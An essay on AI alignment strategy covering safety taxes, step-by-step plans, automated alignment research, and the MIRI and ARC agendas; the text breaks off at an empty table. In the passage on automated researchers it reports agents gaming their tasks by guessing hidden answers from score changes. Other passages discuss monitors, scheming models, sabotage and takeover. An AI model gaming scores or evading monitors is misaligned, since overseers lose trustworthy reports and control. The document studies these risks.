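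Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to another company's model. But much higher taxes could be acceptable for an AI system that does alignment research inside a company, because it isn't competing for customers. If the computing for that research would cost 1% of the next model's budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

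### How far behind a safety tax puts a developer

One way to judge whether a tax is large is to estimate how long falling costs would take to offset it. AI becomes cheaper so quickly that a developer with higher costs can match today's prices fairly soon. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

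Suppose a safety method multiplies running costs by *k*, and the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, the developer using the method pays *k*/*r*ᵗ times what its rivals pay now. The two costs are equal when *r*ᵗ = *k*, so the delay in years is

*t* = ln *k* / ln *r*

A method that doubles running costs therefore puts its user about 3.2 months behind (ln 2 / ln 13 = 0.27 years), while one that adds 10% results in a delay of about two weeks.

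This delay affects price. The developer can offer the same capability on the same day as its rivals at twice the price, or wait 3.2 months and offer it at the price they first charged. If the method always doubles running costs, the delay stays at 3.2 months. But if its cost multiplier doubles every year, the delay grows by 3.2 months each year and reaches about 13 months after four years.

The result is sensitive to how fast prices fall. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly achieved level of performance initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competition removes it. Other ways of measuring prices give much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used the posted prices of more than 3,000 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by roughly half each year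 (0.73 log points).

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in price | Delay if running costs double | Delay if they rise by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly achieved performance | 75-fold | 1.9 months | 8 days |
| Average on five benchmarks | 13-fold | 3.2 months | 2 weeks |
| The same performance two years later | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months | 3 weeks |
| Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 7 weeks |

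Costs also fall at different rates on different benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold a year on another. At those rates, doubling the running cost would mean a delay of 2.6 months on the first test and 7.1 months on the second.

Zhu found that the price of a completed task stopped falling, because the amount of text that reasoning models used per task grew faster than the price of text fell. This complicates the calculation, since a developer with higher costs would never catch up by waiting if that continued. The quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of price decline moved by 0.49 log points a year.

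The formula assumes that the method affects only running costs. It leaves out delays in training, any loss in the best performance the developer can achieve, and research the developer can't afford because it has lost sales. It also assumes that prices will keep falling at the same rate, and that a developer using the method benefits from this as much as its rivals do. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that prices may be low partly because investors subsidise AI companies. Another pointed out that open-ended work also involves retries and human checking, whose costs may be falling more slowly.

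Even so, the conversion helps explain why people can disagree about whether a tax is acceptable. Leike may be right that many customers will switch away from a product that costs 10% more than a competing one. But a company worried about losing the lead in research may consider a two-week delay trivial. Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman and Bye's work, reported in its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that run on a consumer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Compared with that gap, a three-month delay is a real loss for a leading company, but it probably wouldn't put the company behind everyone else.

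### How a method comes to influence developers

Developers may add a method to their training recipe, as they did with RLHF. They then pay most of the cost once per model, however many people use it. They may also build a method into a product, for example by having a second model monitor an agent's actions. They then pay each time somebody uses the product, and the delay formula applies most directly.

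A test can have influence by delaying a release. It may cost little to run, but the developer can lose weeks of sales if the model fails, so the tax depends on how often models fail and how hard the problem is to fix. A result can also trigger other precautions. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) cites a commitment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to take specific measures to secure a model's weights if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained network, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

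Developers may also come to use a method because of a rule or law. A bill proposed in California called for developers to make a "positive safety determination" that excluded hazardous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues considered such requirements too vague because it was unclear what evidence would meet them. A researcher who works out how to produce that evidence could influence every developer that such a law covers, including those with no interest in the research.

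The slowest way for a method to influence AI development is for developers to take up the idea later, perhaps in a different form. Hubinger says one way a proposal can help is by providing a model of how to build safe advanced AI. This sort of influence is hard to predict, because a method that looks like it needs too many resources today might become practical, or might suggest a less demanding method to somebody else.

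An expensive method can still influence developers. A law can require it, or a company may pay for it voluntarily because it fears a scandal or wants to avoid harm. Developers have sometimes accepted substantial costs. They may also adopt an expensive method if customers value the result enough, as they did with InstructGPT.

It isn't enough either for a method to take little money or effort to adopt. Carlsmith notes that decisions about deploying a system depend on what the decision-makers believe about it, as well as on what they stand to gain or lose. A company that is already confident that its model is safe has little reason to adopt even a method that takes no money or effort. Carlsmith sees a related problem with interpretability, which developers don't need to train larger models and probably don't need to sell them. The recent incidents that could probably have been prevented by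 established safeguards also suggest that developers can fail to use practical methods or use them badly.

### Choosing research that developers will find useful

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) makes usefulness to developers an explicit criterion. The company's Alignment Science team wrote it for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks but don't know where to begin, and asks what these researchers could do today that "AI developers will find useful" for the safety of future systems.

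Developers are thus the intended users, but the systems in question don't exist yet. The list reflects both parts of the criterion. It includes oversight that will continue to work on AI smarter than people, which is very close to what Christiano demands. It also includes work on using a model's internal activity to detect bad behaviour, because current techniques need to become more reliable before companies can use them in production models. On control, Anthropic describes having a weaker but trusted model check code written by a stronger one, and wants better estimates of how often such a monitor would miss very rare catastrophic actions.

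A developer's own list is good evidence of what at least one developer wants, but weaker evidence of what that developer will adopt. The team says that it is not a list of what Anthropic itself is working on. Leaving the choice to developers is also risky, because they may welcome a better monitor but have mixed feelings about a test that stops a profitable release or gives a regulator grounds for a fine. A researcher who wants influence should probably also ask regulators and outside evaluators what they would find useful.

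Clymer and colleagues separate the relevant considerations more carefully. They study *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. They describe 16 arguments that could form part of a safety case and rate each as weak, moderate or strong in three respects.

*Practicality* is how close an argument is to being usable. A strong rating means that the argument needs no fundamental research, only work that a frontier company could complete within a year. *Maximum strength* is how much confidence the argument could provide. *Scalability* is how powerful AI systems can become before the argument no longer applies. A moderate rating means that the argument covers systems able to automate at least half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in one of the world's ten largest economies. A strong rating means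 that it covers systems whose combined output people can't reliably evaluate.

Tests for dangerous capabilities show why separate ratings help. Developers train a model on demonstrations to bring out any hidden ability, then give it safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. If it fails by a wide margin, they can argue that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues rate this argument strong on practicality and maximum strength but weak on scalability, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. From a single overall score, readers couldn't tell that the argument works very well for weak systems but can't be used for powerful ones. None of the 16 arguments gets full marks on all three ratings.

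Practicality in this sense measures how much research and engineering a method still needs. It differs from influence because a company may refuse to use a method that is completely ready. A company may be able to make an argument within a year, but doing so might require keeping its best model from customers for most of that year. Clymer and colleagues' ratings would need another column, for cost or willingness, to address the argument from competition.

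### Regulation and agreement

The main objection to the argument from competition is that the rules of the market can change. If every developer has to use a method, none loses customers to a rival that doesn't, so a method's competitiveness depends partly on politics. Leike's original argument allows for such a requirement, since it says companies can't afford large taxes "if there is no enforcement of universal alignment standards".

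The two-developer model shows how changing the rules can change which method developers choose. When each developer lost 0.5 in a disaster, each had a reason to be hasty. Suppose a liability law raises that loss to 1.5 and changes nothing else. If both are careful, each now has an expected payoff of 0.12, and either would get only 0.06 by becoming hasty. Being careful is slightly better even against a hasty rival, with an expected payoff of −0.18 rather than −0.22. Both developers will now choose the careful method, although it reduces performance as much as before.

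Carlsmith supports this point with the history of drug companies. They compete and gain from being first to market, yet this doesn't always produce a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have raised the minimum level of safety far enough. Whether AI will be similar is an empirical question that we can't answer with abstract models.

Christiano's work on the alignment tax allows for both responses. As EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises it, people can find ways to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate, or reduce it through technical research. Christiano's own research aimed to reduce the tax. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano recognised that requiring methods to be competitive, scalable and secure rules out most research programmes, but preferred that critics openly challenge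 these requirements rather than quietly accept weaker ones.

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* does not require a solution to let careful developers compete with "extremely incautious actors", a stronger goal it calls "fully competitive safety". People can also give up some of the benefits of AI in exchange for safety. The paper treats competitiveness and scaling as separate components of a safety goal, so someone can decide how much of each to aim for.

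This objection weakens the case for rejecting every expensive method, but cost still matters. A more expensive method gives companies more reason to lobby against a rule requiring it or to evade that rule, and gives governments more reason to exempt their own industry. The rule must also cover the developers who could otherwise overtake everyone else. Suppose it covers all the leading companies but misses one rival whose costs today are what theirs were six months ago. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a method that doubles running costs sets the leaders back 3.2 months, so they are still cheaper than the rival. A method that multiplies running costs by ten sets them back almost 11 months, and the rival becomes cheaper.

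## The view that a method need only work for the next few generations

A rule requiring every leading developer to use a method doesn't settle how long the method has to keep working. Christiano and Garrabrant wanted methods that would survive very large increases in capability. Other researchers think this asks for too much, and that a method is good enough if it protects people from the next few generations of AI and leaves them better able to deal with the generation after that.

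### The critique of asymptotic reasoning

Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks made an early version of this argument in 2022. They criticised "asymptotic reasoning", or judging safety work by imagining that some quantity has grown without limit. For example, someone might dismiss a monitor because an infinitely capable AI would evade it, or see no point in making AI better at defence because future systems will be good at everything anyway.

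Woodside and Hendrycks reply that the outcome depends on how attackers compare with defenders and which side improves faster. They argue that if we take the attacker's abilities to the limit, we should do the same for the defences, such as AI watchdogs and filters that block attempts to gain power. They compare the attacker to a large company, which may pursue profit ruthlessly but doesn't hire hitmen to kill its rivals' leaders, because governments intervene to prevent that. They accept that such defences wouldn't restrain a system far more intelligent than all the others, and that defending systems might collude with the one they are supposed to restrain.

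They also point out that security engineers usually try to make attacks expensive rather than look for a defence that can't fail. On this approach, raising a system's reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth a lot. If those are the chances of getting through a year without a catastrophe, the expected time until one rises from 1,000 years to 10,000. A researcher who asks only whether a method could ever fail would miss this difference.

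Research that starts from superintelligence also gets little feedback, because nobody knows what kind of system will become superintelligent. And an AI could be extremely dangerous long before superintelligence, for example if it were superhuman only at designing biological weapons.

Woodside and Hendrycks suggest thinking of safety as a trend, which researchers can improve by raising its starting point or its slope. They add that this work shouldn't speed up AI capabilities in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's systems score 40 on some measure of safety, which is just enough. Each new generation gains 5 points without special effort, but the score it needs rises by 7 because it is more capable and people trust it with more. One team finds a method that adds 10 points to every generation's score. Another finds a method that raises the gain per generation from 5 points to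 8.

| Generations from now | Needed | No new method | Higher starting point | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 61 | 55 | 65 | 64 |
| 5 | 75 | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| 10 | 110 | 90 | 100 | 120 |

The higher starting point is better for the first three generations and sufficient for the first five. Only the steeper slope gives a lasting improvement, though it does not help today's systems. Someone who demands that a method work at every level of capability would reject the first team's method, even though it gives researchers five generations to find something better. Christiano worried that they might not find it. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues, which it might not if, for example, models learn to behave well only during tests.

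### Getting help from the first safe systems

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines a goal well short of safety in the limit. Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people build AI agents that are vastly better than human experts at almost any intellectual task, become able to use the agents' main abilities safely, and don't lose control. The agents need only barely qualify as superintelligent. "Safety at all scales" is a much stronger standard, which requires people to be in a position to go on safely to the most powerful agents anyone could ever build. Carlsmith thinks people who ask for "scalable" solutions sometimes mean this stronger standard, or even that the same techniques must work at every level of capability.

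Carlsmith sees no reason to require that a safety method work for maximally capable AI. He thinks people today are badly placed to foresee every problem with such systems, and would do better to get help from the first superintelligent systems they can trust. Those systems might report that they can't find a safe way to go further. That would be bad news, but people working alone wouldn't have done any better.

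Under Carlsmith's definition, a careful developer could solve the problem too late, after a rogue AI had already escaped from a careless developer.

The same reasoning supports an earlier and easier target. In 2022, Leike proposed an "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product), an AI system aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) uses the term for AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

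Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP first is a better goal than going straight to superintelligence. An MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build an MVP and finish the job with its faster and more plentiful expert help. The MVP route may also work where people alone would fail. The argument doesn't establish that either route would work, and Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that no amount of human-level research would be enough, or that developers would not leave time for it.

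Leike, who had since moved to Anthropic, restated the plan in *Alignment is not solved* (2026): "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly." His optimism is based largely on automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave, for example by threatening it with shutdown, and another model judges the result. The Claude models that Anthropic released in September and November 2025 did much better than those from May. Simple additions to the training data reduced one category of misbehaviour by AI agents to almost nothing.

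But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He also admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear test of success, and alignment research is such a task.

An alignment MVP lowers the capability level at which today's methods have to work. RLHF, for example, might be good enough to train a research assistant whose work people can still check.

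### Plans that their authors expect to revise

Google DeepMind's published approach to safety also has a limited range. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) considered methods with stronger theoretical guarantees but weren't sure these would be ready in time. They found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they wanted an "anytime" approach, which the company could implement quickly if necessary.

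This ties their methods to the current paradigm. They concentrate on measures that developers can easily add to their existing ways of building models, such as using AI to help people oversee training. If training still produces a misaligned model, the second line of defence is to treat it as an untrusted insider by monitoring it and limiting what it can access.

Shah and colleagues' approach covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They see nothing that would stop AI from exceeding human level, but they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. They plan for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the "next several scales" and expect to change the approach as new evidence and ideas appear.

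They can do this only if progress is roughly continuous, meaning general capabilities don't jump when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers could then test their methods at each step and discover a false assumption while the consequences were still manageable. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a single jump from current chatbots to AI that could replace all human workers would very likely bring some major problem they hadn't foreseen.

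Continuity in this sense doesn't guarantee much time. Suppose that one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Four generations take

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months

Developers can still test their methods four times, but the last generation takes only about six weeks. Shah and colleagues foresee such acceleration and suggest that AI may have to take over more of the safety work, which makes their approach similar to Leike's.

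The computer scientist Boaz Barak is less willing to rely on that. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) uses graphs to illustrate Barak's impressions, not to plot data. Barak thinks models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to attack remain unsolved. Barak's research therefore aims mainly to make the alignment trend steeper.

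Barak disagrees with people who argue that current models are already aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He argues that the field needs more than one clever idea. Researchers need ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to people's intentions, which will take many rounds of experiments. AI can help with the experiments but "will not be a magic bullet". He also says people can't wait for AI to solve the problem, because companies will meanwhile deploy it where mistakes matter more, including in research on making AI more capable.

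Barak still thinks many rounds of experiments can work. AI has arguably passed the point at which people can supervise it reliably by themselves, yet alignment has continued to improve. Barak attributes this partly to models not seeming to scheme or collude much, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. This is encouraging for the step-by-step view, but models could begin to scheme. Developers would then struggle even to measure alignment, because models can often tell what situation they are in.

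### Anthropic's automated researchers

Two experiments in 2026 tested how much alignment research AI can already do. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for an AI that is more capable than they are. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

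PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student gets when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

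The winning method also worked beyond the original dataset. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The best human-tuned method scored about half as much on coding. The second method the team tried on new tasks reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

The gains did not carry over when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. The score improved by only half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they did a poor job of drawing out the model's existing knowledge. Anthropic describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it had scored 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would have done better.

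The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The team disqualified the cheating entries it found.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved on to problems closer to a developer's daily work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For each kind, the agents proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked its scores on several tests and tried again. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models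 up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method for one of seven of these problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, which could learn from about 150 attempts, while the people couldn't revise their ideas.

The improvements may have made the models worse at following instructions. In an appendix to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report drops in all ten cases, of 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The drops were within the margin of error, and the check for lost capability would reliably catch only those larger than about 11 to 13 points. A developer would want a more precise estimate of any such loss.

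The August study's second production test had a better result. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

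This is quite close to a model helping to align a somewhat stronger successor, which the step-by-step view depends on. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model might need.

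### Research that looks right

Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research have no such score. For example, developers have to decide what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Experts disagree about such questions, and human judgment of the answers may be systematically wrong.

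Bowkis and colleagues set aside the danger that AI systems doing research might deliberately sabotage their work. Even honest systems could produce convincing research with serious mistakes. If developers train them on human approval, they learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss. They may also make kinds of mistakes that people don't expect. For example, a system might put "scheming" in the filename of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

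Mistakes are also likely to be correlated, because copies of one model share the same training. Suppose that developers run ten tests on a new model, and each would miss a scheming model half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a false assumption that makes every one of them useless. The chance that all ten miss it is then

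0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101

or about 10%, which is 100 times as high. A developer who didn't know about the assumption would be far too confident, even if each test had been carried out perfectly.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes like this. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can depend on that, because researchers might discover the mistake only after a company has deployed a dangerous model. This is a problem for Barak's many rounds of experiments as well as for automated research, because experiments can correct a method only if its failures are visible and people survive them.

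Leike answers that people will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, since alignment research is their area of expertise. They can also ask the AI to replicate its most interesting results many times. Replication helps with chance errors, but it won't expose a false assumption if every replication relies on it.

Carlsmith suggests starting with research that people know how to evaluate. People can check many experiments and mathematical proofs fairly well, but they have a much worse record on questions they can only think about. Automated researchers could therefore begin with experiments, including some on how to catch errors in research on those harder questions. This order seems sensible, though it isn't clear how much of the harder research could be replaced by experiments.

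A safety method doesn't become more trustworthy because an AI invented it. *Automation collapse* argues that if people check AI-made methods with ordinary experiments, those methods need the same scrutiny as human-made ones. Wen and colleagues' winning method is an example. We can't tell from its high score whether it would work when the teacher is a person and the student is superhuman.

### Human attention

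Even if people can recognise good research, they may not have time to read it. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods. Reviewing them all for half an hour each would take one person about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run, but the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour, and at that rate the review would cost about $120,000.

The team dealt with this by having other AI models read the code for possible cheating, and they flagged 39 of the 1,601 cases. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked it, so the checker may share the researcher's blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, though future agents might.

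Some researchers think human judgment is already the main constraint. Africa (2026) argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the difficult part is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which ones matter, and that AI was unlikely to replace people at this within 18 months. The UK's AI Security Institute lists limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

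How much this slows research depends on how much of the work needs people. If human judgment takes up 20% of the time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research becomes at most 1/0.2 = 5 times as fast. If it takes up 2%, the limit is 50 times. Leike says decisions based on research taste currently take a very small fraction of the team's time. But that fraction could grow if the agents produce many more results that need a decision.

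The speed of alignment research matters because capabilities research may accelerate at the same time. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6–12 months, when AI has become good enough to do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) disputes their assumption that alignment research will speed up along with the risks. Chen and colleagues warn that, although their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour to train, some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where researchers get feedback sooner.

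### The last step that people can check

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a chain. People make sure that the first AI researcher isn't scheming, that AI researcher helps establish that the second isn't, and so on up to superintelligence. Small chances of error would build up, as in Garrabrant's chains of predictions. If ten independent assessments were each 95% likely to be right, they would all be right only about 60% of the time. A mistake could also be hard to undo, because a scheming model that passed its assessment would then help assess the next one.

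Anthropic's Alignment Science team has said that safety research becomes much easier if the first models capable of doing it are well aligned. If they aren't, developers will at best be unable to use their most capable tools, and at worst will trust those models and fail to notice the sabotage.

At some point in the chain, people will no longer be able to judge the evidence themselves. They might then use debate or another form of scalable oversight, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing versions have no good way to combine many pieces of correlated, uncertain evidence. Otherwise, they must hope that an AI that learned good judgment on questions people can check will also show it on questions they can't. Either way, developers need a method that works when people can't judge the evidence, which is what Christiano originally asked for. The step-by-step plan gives them more time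 and help to find one.

Leike responds that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level AI researcher could too. If neither can, the best outcome is probably the one Carlsmith describes, in which trustworthy AI systems report that they don't know how to continue safely. A developer would then have to stop, perhaps while its competitors carried on.

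## The view that methods should be ready before developers need them

A developer that stopped because nobody knew how to continue safely would need a new idea, probably in a hurry. Some researchers think people should look for that idea now, even though it would not yet apply to any frontier model or influence how developers build one. The case for doing so is that it might do both later, when current methods have failed.

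### Principled and messy designs

MIRI was for many years the best-known organization doing such work. Its researchers distinguished "messy" AI, which developers find through a large search such as the training of a neural network, from "principled" AI, which developers would design from a theory of good reasoning. They preferred principled AI because its designers would know why it behaved as it did.

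The minimax algorithm is a small example. It plays games such as chess by choosing the move with the best outcome if the opponent replies as well as possible. People could have discovered it by observing their own thinking during a game, and when a program uses it, we can see the reason for each move. MIRI hoped to find similarly clear algorithms for reasoning in general by studying idealised agents, an approach known as agent foundations. Its researchers didn't expect ordinary AI research to find them. For example, someone could train a network to guess which mathematical conjectures are true and still not know how to assign probabilities to conjectures, because they couldn't see what the network had learned.

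Christiano preferred to build an "aligned analog" of whatever technique worked best. Safety researchers are a small minority of AI researchers, so he thought they were unlikely to invent a better way of building AI on their own. He also suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, in which case no simple theory would describe it. If a technique proved impossible to align, he wanted to know exactly why, partly because a clear reason would help persuade people to coordinate.

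MIRI needed some way for its approach to reach the people building AI. Some of its researchers hoped that a principled system would outperform unaligned ones, so that its builders could prevent an unaligned system from rapidly improving itself. This would have made the method competitive, but a small nonprofit would have had to beat the rest of the field. A more modest hope was that many researchers would each try an idea that was unlikely to work, and much of the field would then switch to whichever one did.

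Neither happened. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) recalled that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It moved its main effort to policy and public communication, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It thought this was very unlikely to work too, but more likely than anything else it knew of. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky still held a similar view in August 2026. In a debate published by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, he said that current human institutions were not capable of aligning superintelligence.

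MIRI's verdict is mainly about timing. MIRI wrote in its update that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made it seem more plausible that people could build catastrophically dangerous AI with few or no further advances in algorithms, which left less time for theory. One reader replied that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, and that conceptual breakthroughs often look impossible until they arrive. For example, physicists spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein published special relativity. That is a fair reason not to call the problem unsolvable, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough by a particular date.

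### Christiano's return to ARC

In August 2026, Christiano returned to ARC, which he had founded, as executive director. He explained why in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). He thinks there is a substantial chance (20–30%) that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan. But he thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, and a little into fundamentally new methods.

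Under ARC's plan, researchers would first find a *mechanistic explanation* of how a network behaves during training, an account that derives the behaviour from the network's own computations. They would use it to predict how the network will behave in new situations. With those predictions, they would design a better training objective, which penalises a model for what it would do in new situations as well as for what it does in training.

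This could solve a problem that ordinary training cannot. Suppose one model is honest, and another is honest only when it believes it is in training. Both give the same answers during training, so an objective based only on those answers scores them equally. An objective based on how the models work could, in principle, penalise the second.

Nobody would need to be able to read the explanation. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that decides not to play well in certain games. ARC's tools would never report that the program wasn't trying, but their estimate of its chance of winning one of those games would be lower, because the explanation would include whatever was making it lose. Similarly, developers could use the tools to estimate how likely an investigation of some incident would be to reveal something terrible. This would still miss a takeover hidden so well that an investigation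 would find nothing, and Christiano acknowledges that ARC doesn't have a complete answer to that.

### Estimating without sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) made the plan more concrete by setting the goal of outperforming random sampling. Random sampling is the usual way to learn what a network does, and it means running the network on many inputs and counting the results. It is bad at finding rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests will miss it about 99% of the time.

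A mechanistic estimate must never assume that the cases nobody has examined resemble those that somebody has. A June 2026 post by a researcher at ARC illustrates this by asking what share of whole numbers have an even number of prime factors. Suppose, to simplify the example, that we want the answer for 1,000 numbers, and we check ten and find that seven qualify. Sampling gives an estimate of 70%. A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect about half and changes its answer only for the numbers it has checked:

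(7 + 990 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 50.2%

If the starting assumption is wrong, this can be a terrible estimate. ARC hopes that whenever such an assumption fails, some structure explains why, and that researchers can give this structure to the estimator as "advice".

For a neural network, ARC would collect the advice by watching training and recording each new structure as it forms. Starting from the finished network might not work, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. The estimator would then calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and developers would train the model until that probability was acceptably small.

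### Two bets and a stopping rule

Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of a table, physicists will eventually work out why, and their calculations will agree with the simulation. Mathematicians have a similar record of explaining surprising patterns in the primes. Nobody can do this for a large language model. We can measure its success rate on a set of mathematics problems, but we can't derive it. Christiano thinks such models differ from other computations only in being more complicated, and he considers this bet very likely to be correct.

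He gives less than even odds to the other bet, that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found most of their interesting patterns by hand and could usually explain them by hand. Developers now find far more complex behaviour by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, and ARC hopes to find the explanations the same way.

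Christiano says ARC is therefore prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. Suppose that explaining a small network takes as much compute as training it, but the compute needed for explanation grows with the 1.5th power of the compute needed for training. Explaining a network that takes a million times as much compute to train would then take 1,000 times as much compute as training it. No developer would use such a method, so ARC's rule makes it consider competitiveness long before a method works.

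Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. To see how these figures might fit together, suppose that success would halve the risk, from 20% to 10%. A 10% chance of success would then be worth one percentage point on average. The 0.4-point figure makes sense if ARC's work in this period adds only four points to the chance of success:

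0.04 × 10 = 0.4

(This ignores the smaller ways in which Christiano thinks the work could help.)

These are personal estimates, and some people who know the plan well disagree with them. Matolcsi (2025), who worked at ARC until January 2025, wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and considered that much too high. But a low chance of success isn't a strong objection to one project among many. If 20 independent projects each had a 10% chance of producing a new method, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Christiano also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6–12 months.

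### How far ARC has got

ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of simple networks whose weights are random. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The ones ARC has studied longest are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

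| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
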